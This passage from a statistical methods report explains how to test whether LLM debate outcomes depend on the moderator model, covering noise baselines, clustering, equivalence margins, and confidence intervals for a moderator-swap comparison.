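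*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) has no moderator, but its design is a good template for a moderator test. Its 480 debates cover every combination of two models for one speaking role, two for the other, three assigned positions, two styles of persuasion and two wordings of the issue. Each of the 48 combinations has exactly ten debates, so no pairing of models gets easier conditions than another. A moderator test can use the same design with the moderator in place of one of the speaking roles. If the moderator acts only at the end, researchers need just one set of statements per debater model, which they can give to both moderators.

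Hu and colleagues come close to a crossed design with debaters and moderators of two sizes. They trained their moderator by rewarding good decisions about when to stop and what to answer. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning:

| Debaters | Moderator | MATH500 | StrategyQA |
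|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 35.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 28.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 23.4 | 56.4 |

Meta made all of these models, and they differ mainly in size. With the larger debaters, the smaller moderator got 39 fewer of 500 mathematics problems right than the larger moderator did, but only 4 fewer of 500 yes-or-no questions. No run paired small debaters with a large moderator, so we can't tell whether a good moderator makes up for weak debaters or needs good arguments to work with.

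The swap also weakened the study's main finding. With the 8B moderator, training beat an ordinary prompted judge on all five benchmarks. With the 3B moderator, it won on three and lost on MATH500 and AMC, another mathematics test. The drop on AMC, from 27.7% to 22.9%, is only four of its 83 questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from training and not from the moderator's size, but their results support this for three of the benchmarks and not for mathematics.

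Two further experiments used a Llama 8B moderator with Qwen debaters. On MATH500, the moderator beat majority voting by 1 point with Qwen-2.5-14B debaters and by 29.2 points with Qwen-3-30B debaters, so a moderator's value evidently can depend heavily on the debaters. Part of the larger gain may come from formatting. Qwen-3-30B scored only 37.8% alone, less than the older and smaller Qwen-2.5-14B, and the moderator may have restated its answers in a form that the scoring program could read. Neither experiment includes a Qwen moderator for comparison, so they don't measure the effect of the moderator's vendor.

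### One prompt or several

The original prompt was usually written while testing it on the original model, so it may suit the replacement badly, even though reusing it word for word seems the fairest choice. Rewriting the prompt for each model is also a problem because wording alone can change a result, as it did when Reza asked a moderator to build consensus.

Elasky and colleagues measured how much the prompt matters. Their original prompt told the judge to work through an example, to treat the solver's defence as biased, and to name a specific failing input before rejecting a solution. It also said to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They removed all four instructions and ran both Qwen judges again on the saved transcripts. The advantage of debate over consultancy changed as follows:

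| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.140 | +0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.033 | +0.019 |

Moving to the larger judge reduces the advantage by an estimated 0.107 under the original prompt and 0.054, about half as much, under the simpler one. A study that used only one prompt would have missed this difference.

The simpler prompt raised the smaller Qwen judge's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774 but lowered the debate score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 0.787 to 0.732. The judges had to return their verdicts in JSON, and the share of gpt-oss-20B's debate verdicts that were valid fell from over 99% to 87%. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the deleted instructions had also been helping this judge format its output, so at least part of the drop in its score may be unrelated to its judgment.

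Formatting failures can be mistaken for moderator dependence. Suppose two moderators both reach full consensus in 80% of the debates where they produce a readable proposal. The first moderator always produces one, but the second does so in only 87% of debates. If the program counts an unreadable proposal as a failed debate, the second moderator's consensus rate is 0.87 × 80%, or about 70%, and the whole ten-point gap comes from formatting. Dropping the debates with unreadable proposals can also mislead, because a model may produce more of them in long or heated debates. Researchers should allow both moderators the same number of retries, then report the share of readable proposals and the consensus rate with and without the unreadable ones.

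Some programs hide these failures. In the system by Wang and colleagues, if a call to the moderator fails, the debaters speak in a fixed order. If the moderator can't produce a usable final verdict, the program assembles one from the debaters' first findings. These fallbacks are sensible in a working product, but in a swap an unreliable moderator gets credit for the program's work, so the researchers need to count how often the program uses them.

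The main test should give every moderator the same prompt, so that only the model changes. This fits the definition of moderator dependence. A useful second test is to adapt the prompt to each model, which shows how well each can moderate when a competent team writes its prompt. For a fair comparison, the team should spend the same effort on every moderator's prompt, including the original's, and develop the prompts on separate debates before the real runs begin. If two moderators differ under the shared prompt but not under adapted ones, the shared prompt probably suited one of them better.

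### Two results that mostly held

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, asked whether a team of different models finds better solutions than several copies of one model. Three models each proposed a solution to an optimisation problem without seeing the others' work. In some runs, a program then picked the proposal with the best score. In others, a model called the synthesizer combined the three, much as a moderator writes a synthesis, although nobody had debated. To check that the result did not depend on the synthesizer, Ann and colleagues tried three. The advantage of the mixed team, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

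| Synthesizer | Advantage of mixed team | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.234 | +0.106 to +0.355 |
| GPT-4o | +0.176 | +0.049 to +0.303 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.170 | +0.044 to +0.298 |

All three intervals lie above zero, and the estimates differ by far less than the width of any interval. The runs without a synthesizer don't explain this agreement, because the figure for Claude equals the gap between the published averages for runs with a synthesizer (0.407 for mixed teams and 0.173 for single-model teams).

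The design limited how much the synthesizer could affect the result. It received the score of every proposal, and on five of seven tasks it copied the best one at least 80% of the time. The reported figure is also a difference between two kinds of team, so a synthesizer that improved both equally would not change it. A moderator's effect on a consensus rate would not cancel out in this way, because the rate is not a comparison between teams.

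Agreement between synthesizers also doesn't test for other weaknesses. The experiment used only three tasks, and one of them, an overlap problem named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, contributed much of the effect. Excluding that task lowers the advantage from +0.188 to +0.014 in the runs without a synthesizer. In the runs with Claude, the published averages for the other two tasks give an advantage of about +0.14.

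In an older test of rankings, *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had pairs of models debate each of 25 topics twice, with the roles reversed the second time. A model won a topic if the judge, GPT-4, preferred it both times. They then repeated the debates between Llama-2-13b and eight other models with Llama-3-70b as the judge. The overall winner was the same in seven of the eight pairings.

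The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, which beat Llama-2-13b by 5 topics to 0 under GPT-4 but lost to it by 8 to 4 under Llama-3-70b. Meta made both Llama models, so bias towards a related model may have contributed to the reversal. Even where the winner stayed the same, the margin could change a lot. For example, Llama-2-13b beat Vicuna-13b by 8 to 0 under GPT-4 and by 17 to 0 under Llama-3-70b. Many verdicts can change in a lopsided contest without changing the winner, so a stable ranking is weaker evidence that two judges give similar verdicts than it may seem.

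### A sweep of moderators in *Reasoning Jury*

Wang and colleagues tested five moderators for each of two juries, more than any of these studies did. The jurors looked for errors in 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems, in which people had already marked about 780 steps as wrong. Each juror first worked alone, reading the problem and solution and listing the errors it found. For each error, it gave the step, an explanation, a severity rating and a quotation as evidence.

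The juries then reached a joint verdict by either deliberation or consolidation. In deliberation, the jurors discussed their findings under a moderator that could not see the problem or the solution. In consolidation, the jurors had no discussion, and the moderator made a single pass over the problem, the solution and the jurors' findings. It was instructed to check each finding against the solution, merge duplicates, add any errors the jurors missed, and not treat the number of jurors who raised a point as evidence. The consolidating moderator was therefore an extra judge, and it decided the final verdict.

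Wang and colleagues scored the verdicts with a measure called balanced F1. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the jury flagged, and specificity is the share of correct steps that it left alone:

balanced F1 = 2 × recall × specificity / (recall + specificity)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the deliberation scores were as follows, beside each model's score when it judged the solutions alone:

| Jury | Moderator | Score as moderator | Score alone |
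|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium models | gemma-4-31b | 82.0 | 51.3 |
| | gpt-oss-120b (usual moderator) | 80.8 | 65.4 |
| | qwen3.6-27b | 80.5 | 56.3 |
| | minimax-m2.7 | 80.2 | 58.6 |
| | nemotron-3-super | 79.4 | 50.6 |
| Large models | minimax-m3 | 82.3 | 50.4 |
| | glm-5.2 | 81.7 | 69.4 |
| | kimi-k2.6 | 81.4 | 53.8 |
| | deepseek-v4-pro (usual moderator) | 80.2 | 66.5 |
| | nemotron-3-super | 78.6 | 50.6 |

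The best and worst differ by 2.6 points for the small and medium models and by 3.7 for the large ones. In consolidation, the differences were 6.1 and 6.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the moderator plays a key role and needs to be chosen carefully.

In both procedures, every moderator started from the same saved first findings. In consolidation, the jurors do nothing further, so only the moderator changes between runs. In deliberation, the jurors speak again in response to the moderator's instructions, so the discussion was new each time and the scores include any effect of the moderator's steering. For a jury of three on 200 solutions, the first findings took 600 model calls. Consolidation added 200 calls and deliberation added 1,573, so reusing the first findings saves a much smaller share of the calls in deliberation.

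The ranges also need comparing with the noise. With the usual moderators, the 95% confidence intervals for these juries' scores extend about 3 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5. Now suppose that five moderators are equally good and that their scores vary independently by this amount. One score will still be the highest and another the lowest. For five normally distributed scores, the average gap between highest and lowest is 2.33 standard errors:

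expected range ≈ 2.33 × 3/1.96 ≈ 3.6 points

The expected range would be 1.7 points with two moderators and 4.7 with ten, so testing more moderators tends to widen the range even when the choice of moderator makes no difference. Under these assumptions, the deliberation ranges of 2.6 and 3.7 are about what chance alone would produce. With five moderators, chance would produce a range of more than about 6 points in roughly one sweep in twenty, so the consolidation ranges are better evidence of a real effect.

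This calculation probably overstates the role of chance. All the moderators worked on the same 200 solutions and the same first findings, so a difficult solution lowers every score together, and the gaps between moderators vary less than the scores do. If the correlation between scores were 0.75, the expected range would halve to 1.8 points, and the deliberation ranges would look more meaningful. Comparing the moderators solution by solution would settle whether they really differ, but Wang and colleagues don't report this. Nemotron-3-super, the only moderator common to both juries, came last in both, which is a small sign of a real difference. That would happen by chance about once in 25 times if the two sweeps were independent.

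Consolidation may be more sensitive to the choice of moderator because the moderator sees the solution, which makes its own ability to find errors matter more. With qwen3.6-27b as moderator, consolidation scored about 7 points lower than deliberation. In deliberation, the best moderator in the large jury had the lowest score when working alone. But the two procedures also differ in whether the jurors talk to each other and whether their votes count, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding the solution from the moderator makes the results depend less on which model moderates.

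The choice of moderators also limits the sweep. Each of the five moderators was the same model as one of the jurors, so neither jury had an outside moderator, and any favouritism towards a moderator's own model would affect every score.

The main missing control is a repeat with the same moderator. The study includes a few repeats of single jurors, and their scores vary widely. Three runs of qwen3.6-27b on the same solutions, with the same prompt and settings, scored 60.7, 58.0 and 49.3, a range of 11.4 points. A jury's joint verdict probably varies less, but only repeated runs with each moderator could show how much less.

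## Measuring sampling noise and setting the number of debates

A test of a moderator swap should also rerun the original moderator on the same material as a baseline. Suppose that 90 of 100 debates like the library one reach full consensus under moderator A and 86 under moderator B. If A reaches 90 on one run and 85 on the next, a gap of four debates is not unusual. If A reaches 89, 90 and 90 over three runs, there is better reason to think the moderators differ.

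*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 258 tasks that involve images and software tools, and a judge model decides whether the agent succeeded at each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged the same saved records of one agent, Kimi 2.6, three times and passed between 40.4% and 41.9% of them. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.0 Flash passed 50.4% and a Qwen model 51.1%. Both results are at least 8.5 points above Claude's highest, while Claude's three results were within 1.5 points of each other, so the choice of judge clearly affected this agent's score. The ranking of the agents, however, stayed nearly the same under all three judges.

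An overall rate can also hide changes in individual debates. Suppose that a team has a large set of saved debates and runs each moderator twice on all of them. A's two runs give different outcomes in 6% of the debates, B's two runs in 8%, and a run of A differs from a run of B in 9%. Without the baselines, 9% might look like the effect of the swap, but most of it is noise. If *d* is the share of debates whose outcome differs between two runs, and *p* is a debate's probability of full consensus under a given moderator, then for independent runs:

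*d*(A, B) − ½ × [*d*(A, A) + *d*(B, B)] = average of (*p*(A) − *p*(B))²

The left side is 9% − 7% = 2%. The square root of 0.02 is 0.14, so the two moderators' chances of producing consensus in the same debate typically differ by about 14 points. Both moderators could still produce consensus in 90% of debates overall, if A does better on some debates and B on others. But with only 100 debates, an excess of two debates could easily be due to chance.

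### What each kind of repeat measures

Noise can come from the debaters' statements, the moderator's synthesis, the votes and the choice of questions. How much of the debate researchers repeat determines which of these they measure:

| What researchers repeat | What stays the same | Noise in the result |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Question, statements, synthesis | Votes |
| The synthesis and the vote | Question, statements | Moderator and votes |
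| The whole debate | Question | Debaters, moderator and votes |
| The whole debate on new questions | Only the design | All of these, plus variation between questions |

For a moderator that takes part in the discussion, the baseline has to be a repeat of the whole debate.

To separate the sources, researchers can subtract variances. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into two parts:

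total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

When outcomes are either yes or no, the variance within a question is half the share of outcomes that differ between two runs. With moderator A, 90% of debates end in full consensus, so the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Repeating only the synthesis and the vote changes 6% of outcomes, so the moderator and the votes contribute 0.03. If repeating the whole debate changes 14%, the variance within a question is 0.07, and the debaters' statements account for the other 0.04. The remaining 0.02 of the total variance comes from differences between questions.

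Ma and colleagues measured two of these levels. They repeated only the judging, as described above, and they also repeated everything, with a new run of the agent and of the model that plays its user. These are the standard deviations of the success rate over three runs, in percentage points:

| Agent | Everything repeated | Only the judging repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

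For GPT-5.4, subtracting the squares leaves about 0.75 points for the agent and the simulated user. For Kimi 2.6, the subtraction is impossible because repeating everything produced less variation than repeating one part of it. This is probably because three runs are too few. The 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half to six times the estimate.

Wang recommends calculating the noise for each question and then averaging, instead of comparing a few overall scores. In an example with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% success rate, this made the variance of the noise estimate about 500 times smaller without extra runs. A debate study should therefore save the outcome of every debate in every run, not just the totals.

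Neither standard deviation for GPT-5.4 includes the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. The usual formula for a proportion does include it, and gives a standard error of about 3.1 points for a 41.5% success rate on 258 tasks. A study that measures noise only by repeating the same questions can therefore look much more precise than it is.

### Debaters change their answers without any debate

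Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how much debaters vary when nobody is trying to persuade them. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of those questions, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, which gave 5,200 pairs of a copy and a question:

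| What the copy saw before answering again | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other copies | 37.0% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Without the first condition, a reader might attribute all of the 46.9% to the influence of the other copies. More than half of the answers that changed in the second condition also changed in the first, though not always to the same new answer.

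The 37% isn't a pure measure of random variation, because the copies were told to reconsider. They had also already disagreed on these questions, so their answers were probably less stable than usual. In a cleaner test, Hao and colleagues asked the model all 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three times each in separate, identical calls. Of the pairs of answers to the same question, 22.4% disagreed, and nearly a third of the questions produced at least one disagreement.

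Hao and colleagues then gave the model one of its earlier GPQA-Diamond answers and asked for another. It changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Both figures are below 22.4%, probably because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to keep it.

For a same-moderator baseline, the repeat should be a new call with exactly the original prompt and material. If the moderator's earlier synthesis is in its context, the repeat may understate sampling noise. An instruction to improve on that synthesis adds changes unrelated to sampling noise.

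Each moderator also needs its own baseline, because models differ widely in how often they change their answers on reconsideration. When asked to reconsider MMLU-Pro questions without seeing any other answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Each model was tested on the questions on which its own copies had disagreed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

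### Temperature 0 and the number of runs

Hao and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 0 in their main experiment. Identical calls often give different answers at that setting, even though the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. The rounding of numbers inside the model depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses.

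In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the scores of AI agents that fix software bugs vary between runs. They ran three models in two agent programs, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature. Each combination of model, program and temperature attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six model-program pairs and no lower in the other two.

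Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and made a faulty repair, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. A moderator's synthesis is much shorter than these runs, but one different word early in a proposal could similarly lead to a different compromise.

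Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the result being tested. In one of the two programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. A moderator swap should therefore use the original study's temperature.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. For a standard deviation *σ* between runs and a true difference *Δ*, the number of runs for each system is:

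*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*Δ*]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs and detecting a one-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

The nine runs covered 500 tasks each, or 4,500 attempts per system. A run of only 50 debates would be noisier. If each debate varied as much as each of these tasks, the standard deviation would be √10 times larger, or about 4.7 points. Detecting a two-point difference would then take about 88 runs, or roughly 4,400 debates per moderator, which is about the same total.

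These figures also apply only to the 500 tasks the study used, because repeating those tasks does not show whether another 500 would give the same result.

### Ten samples of one scenario are not ten scenarios

Ten runs of the library debate are not ten independent pieces of evidence about debates in general, because if the library question happens to be easy to settle, it is easy all ten times. Statisticians call this clustering, and it matters for the moderator swap by Cooper and Velásquez, in which repeated samples of a few scenarios produced consensus rates of 90% and 88%.

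The design effect measures how much information clustering costs. With *m* samples per scenario and a correlation *r* between samples of the same scenario, it is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of debates by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent debates. With ten debates per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so fifty debates on five scenarios provide as much information as about 18 independent ones. At 90% consensus, this raises the standard error from 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

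The correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. In the moderator A example, it is 0.02/0.09, or about 0.2. A correlation of this size would arise if debates reached consensus 97% of the time in four out of five scenarios and 63% of the time in the fifth.

Real correlations can be much higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen et al., 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. At a correlation of 0.744, fifty debates on five scenarios would give as much information as between six and seven independent debates. The correlation may well differ for debates, where the outcome depends on several models and a vote,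 so researchers should estimate it in a pilot. In the programming study, two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate the correlation with an average error of about 0.1.

More samples per scenario can't make up for a lack of scenarios, because the equivalent number of independent debates approaches a limit, the number of scenarios divided by the correlation *r*. With five scenarios and a correlation of 0.2, any number of runs is equivalent to at most 25 independent debates.

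In an extreme case, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages. They estimate that establishing the differences they observed between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each pairing. Even that many runs would show only which agent is better at this one task. The finished programs kept only a third of their improvement when tested on flights from a later year.

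The importance of clustering depends on what the study claims. If Cooper and Velásquez wanted to describe only the scenarios they used, differences between scenarios would not count as error, and the usual formula would give too wide an interval. The same formula gives too narrow an interval for a claim about moral dilemmas in general. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in each direction. Most readers of a consensus study want the general claim, so the calculation should normally include the design effect.

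### Showing that two moderators are equivalent

A non-significant difference between two moderators is not evidence that they are equal, because a team that runs very few debates will probably find no significant difference even if its result depends on the moderator.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the moderators differ by an important amount, and requires evidence that they don't. Researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. They then use two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out moderator B's consensus rate being lower than A's by the margin or more, and whether the data rule out it being higher by the margin or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the moderators count as equivalent within that margin. In practice, researchers check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference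 lies inside the margin. They use a 90% interval because each test leaves 5% at one end.

A significance test and an equivalence test can give any combination of answers. These invented results all use independent debates and a ten-point margin:

| Debates per moderator | Consensus under A and B | 90% interval for A minus B, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
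| 20 | 90% and 80% | −8.4 to +28.4 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | 90% and 85% | −0.4 to +10.4 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | 90% and 90% | −4.9 to +4.9 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 90% and 87% | +1.3 to +4.7 | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four comparisons found no significant difference, but only one of those three supports a claim of equivalence. With 2,000 debates per moderator, the test detects a real difference that is too small to matter under the chosen margin.

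The choice of margin can decide whether two systems pass an equivalence test. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of five LLM agents with a simpler system on questions about Korean policy reports. Under one method of grading, the larger system's average correctness score was 0.06 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.20. These two systems would pass with a margin of 0.25 but fail with a margin of 0.10. Khoeurn and colleagues conclude that the advantage in correctness is not robust, which their data support, but they don't claim that the systems are equally correct.

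Researchers should therefore set the margin before they see the results and base it on the claim they want to protect. If a new debate format raises full consensus from 60% to 90%, a ten-point margin is reasonable, because a moderator effect just under ten points would leave most of the gain intact. If the format raises consensus only from 86% to 90%, a moderator effect within the same margin could be larger than the whole gain. A ten-point margin also allows a large relative change in failures when consensus is high, since a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of debates that don't reach full consensus.

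### How many debates a swap needs

Suppose that both moderators truly reach full consensus in 90% of debates, and that a team wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the debates are independent, the number needed for each moderator is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 1.282 comes from the 80% power. When there is no true difference, either of the two tests could fail by chance, so the 20% risk of failure is split into 10% for each. A ten-point margin then requires about 155 debates per moderator, and a five-point margin about 617.

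These figures are optimistic because the moderators are unlikely to be exactly equal. If B's true rate is 88%, the ten-point margin requires about 200 debates per moderator and the five-point margin about 1,340. Lower consensus rates also increase the noise. If both moderators have a rate of 70%, the ten-point margin requires about 360 debates per moderator.

Clustering multiplies the required number of debates by the design effect. With ten debates per scenario and a within-scenario correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 155 debates to 434, which takes 44 scenarios.

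Pairing the moderators on the same cached statements has the opposite effect, because a hard debate tends to lower both results. Wang gives the variance of the difference between two systems on the same questions as:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two results vary together. If two moderators at 90% judged unrelated debates, their outcomes would differ 18% of the time. In the example at the start of this section, A and B differed in only 9% of the saved debates. This halves the variance of the difference, so the ten-point margin requires 78 sets of statements instead of 155, with each moderator using every set once.

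A study can combine pairing with several samples per scenario. The correlation that matters is then the one between differences: if A beats B in one sample of the library debate, how likely is A to beat B in the next? This can be low even when the scenarios vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose it is 0.05, which would mean that the gap between the moderators varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The design effect for ten samples falls to 1.45. The four designs compare as follows:

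| Design | Debates per moderator, 10-point margin | Debates per moderator, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent debates | 155 | 617 |
| Ten samples per scenario, correlation 0.2 | 434 (44 scenarios) | 1,728 (173 scenarios) |
| Paired, one sample per scenario | 78 | 309 |
| Paired, ten samples per scenario, correlation of differences 0.05 | 113 (12 scenarios) | 448 (45 scenarios) |

The design with 12 scenarios needs a few more scenarios in practice, because the formula assumes that the variation between scenarios is known, but 12 scenarios give only a rough estimate of it.

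Pairing also helps explain why Wang seems to disagree with Zhou and colleagues about repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty in a single model's score. They found that unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for a typical model by only 14%, since most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Wang compared two models and found that averaging repeats can make such comparisons much more sensitive. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two models fell from 11 points to 8 with pairing alone, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Pairing removes much of the variation between problems, leaving mostly noise from random generation, which averaging repeats can reduce. Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so it is still unknown whether debates behave the same way.

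The best number of samples per scenario also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for it, which in terms of the correlation *r* is:

*m* = √[(1 − *r*)/*r* × (cost of a new scenario / cost of one more debate)]

If writing and checking a new scenario costs as much as running four debates, the formula gives four samples per scenario at a correlation of 0.2. For a paired comparison, counting a debate run under both moderators as one unit of cost, it gives about nine when the correlation between differences is 0.05. A team with few scenarios and a small budget for new ones will usually do better to write more scenarios first, because repeating debates can't show how the moderators would compare on untested questions.

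## Comparing two moderators: 36 of 40 against 44 of 50

The moderator swap by Cooper and Velásquez is small by these standards. It reused 50 sets of debater statements, ten from each of five scenarios. Full consensus was 90% (36 of 40) under the original moderator and 88% (44 of 50) under its replacement, and Cooper and Velásquez conclude that the consensus signal is "not moderator-specific". The counts support a weaker conclusion, because 50 debates leave a wide margin of error and the 90% omits ten debates that never got a synthesis.

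### From opening statements to the final vote

Narration-of-thought is a prompt that makes a model reason about a dilemma as a first-person story. The model has to name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the outcome, follow each option at least two steps ahead, say what remains uncertain, and only then commit to a decision. Cooper and Velásquez first tested the prompt on single models and then built a debate around it, with rounds numbered 0 to 4:

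| Round | What the moderator does | What the three debaters do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Give opening statements in narrative form |
| 1 | Nothing | Rebut one another |
| 2 | Nothing | State their final positions |
| 3 | Writes a synthesis of the final positions | Accept, reject, or accept with modifications |
| 4 | Writes a second proposal that addresses the modifications | Vote yes or no |

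The Round 4 vote determines whether a debate reaches full consensus.

Results from simpler designs show why it matters who moderates. Full consensus occurred in 6% of debates when the debaters only argued and chose from a fixed list of actions, and in 9% when they could propose their own. In Round 3, no debater rejected the moderator's synthesis, but full consensus was 0% because every debater asked for a different modification. It rose to 95% in the Round 4 vote. By then the moderator had incorporated the modifications, but the debaters could also no longer ask for more. Cooper and Velásquez made both changes at once, so the increase can't be credited to the moderator's writing alone.

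The researchers designed the five scenarios (hospital_allocation, pharma_whistleblower, aging_parent, av_engineer and research_volunteer) to set stakeholders against one another. In av_engineer, for example, one debater speaks for a future pedestrian. For each scenario, gpt-4o-mini moderated ten debates among gpt-5.4-nano debaters and ten among gpt-4o debaters. Of these 100 debates, 82 got a synthesis and 78 of those ended in full consensus, which gives the published 95%. The other four, all with gpt-5.4-nano debaters, each failed because of a single no vote.

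### What the swap changed

Cooper and Velásquez re-ran Rounds 3 and 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model from another vendor, as moderator, and kept gpt-5.4-nano's statements from Rounds 0 to 2. Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to doubt that the debaters behaved the same way in both arms. In that experiment's main run, gpt-5.4-nano omitted any mention of uncertainty in 50% of its answers to an ordinary step-by-step prompt. One day later, through the same cloud deployment, the figure was 0% on a subset of the scenarios. Cooper and Velásquez think an update to the deployment is the most likely cause, though they also mention sampling variation. If the update came between the two moderators' runs, the votes in the two arms came from slightly different debaters.

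### The published comparison

The paper reports these results for the gpt-5.4-nano debates:

| Moderator | Full consensus | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 36 of 40 | 90% | 76.9% to 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76.2% to 94.4% |

A Wilson interval is a confidence interval for a proportion. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method instead tries every possible true rate *p*, calculates the standard error that *p* would produce, and keeps *p* if the observed rate is close enough to it:

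|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 36 of 40, the lowest true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 90% is 76.9%. At that rate, the standard error is 6.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.1 points, the distance from 76.9% to 90%. The usual formula would give an interval from 81% to 99%.

The two methods differ most when a rate is near 0 or 100%. All 42 gpt-4o debates that got a synthesis reached full consensus, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 42 debates can't rule out a lower rate. The Wilson interval runs from 91.6% to 100%. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for this reason, on subsets as small as 47 pairs of answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many interval methods in simulated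 evaluations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate.

The two Wilson intervals overlap almost completely, but overlap doesn't test the difference between the rates, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when that difference is statistically significant. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, which reports Wilson intervals for several models, warns against using overlap as a formal comparison.

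Cooper and Velásquez compared the counts using Fisher's exact test. Across both arms, 80 of the 90 debates reached full consensus and ten did not. If the moderator made no difference, the ten failures would fall at random among the 90 debates. The test calculates the probability of every possible split of those failures between the group of 40 and the group of 50, then adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. The observed split of four and six has a probability of about 25%, and no other split is more likely, so the sum includes every possible split and gives the published p-value of 1.0.

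The paper also gives an odds ratio of 1.23, where 1 would mean equal odds. The odds of consensus were 36 to 4 (9) under gpt-4o-mini and 44 to 6 (7.3) under Claude Sonnet, and 9 divided by 7.3 is 1.23.

A p-value of 1.0 means only that the failures split between the moderators in the most likely way, and the test would have missed quite large differences. With 36 of 40 under gpt-4o-mini, the p-value would have dropped below 0.05 only if Claude Sonnet's rate had been 72% or lower.

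### An interval for the difference

The paper doesn't give an interval for the difference between the two rates, so the one below was calculated for this report from the published counts. The same is true of the later p-values, intervals and recounts, unless the text credits a source.

Newcombe's method builds an interval for a difference from the two Wilson intervals. Let Claude Sonnet's rate be *p*₁, with Wilson limits *l*₁ and *u*₁, and gpt-4o-mini's rate be *p*₂, with limits *l*₂ and *u*₂. The limits for the difference are:

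lower limit = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √((*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²)

upper limit = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + √((*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)²)

The lower limit combines the room below Claude Sonnet's rate with the room above gpt-4o-mini's. In percentage points:

lower limit = −2 − √(11.8² + 6.0²) ≈ −15

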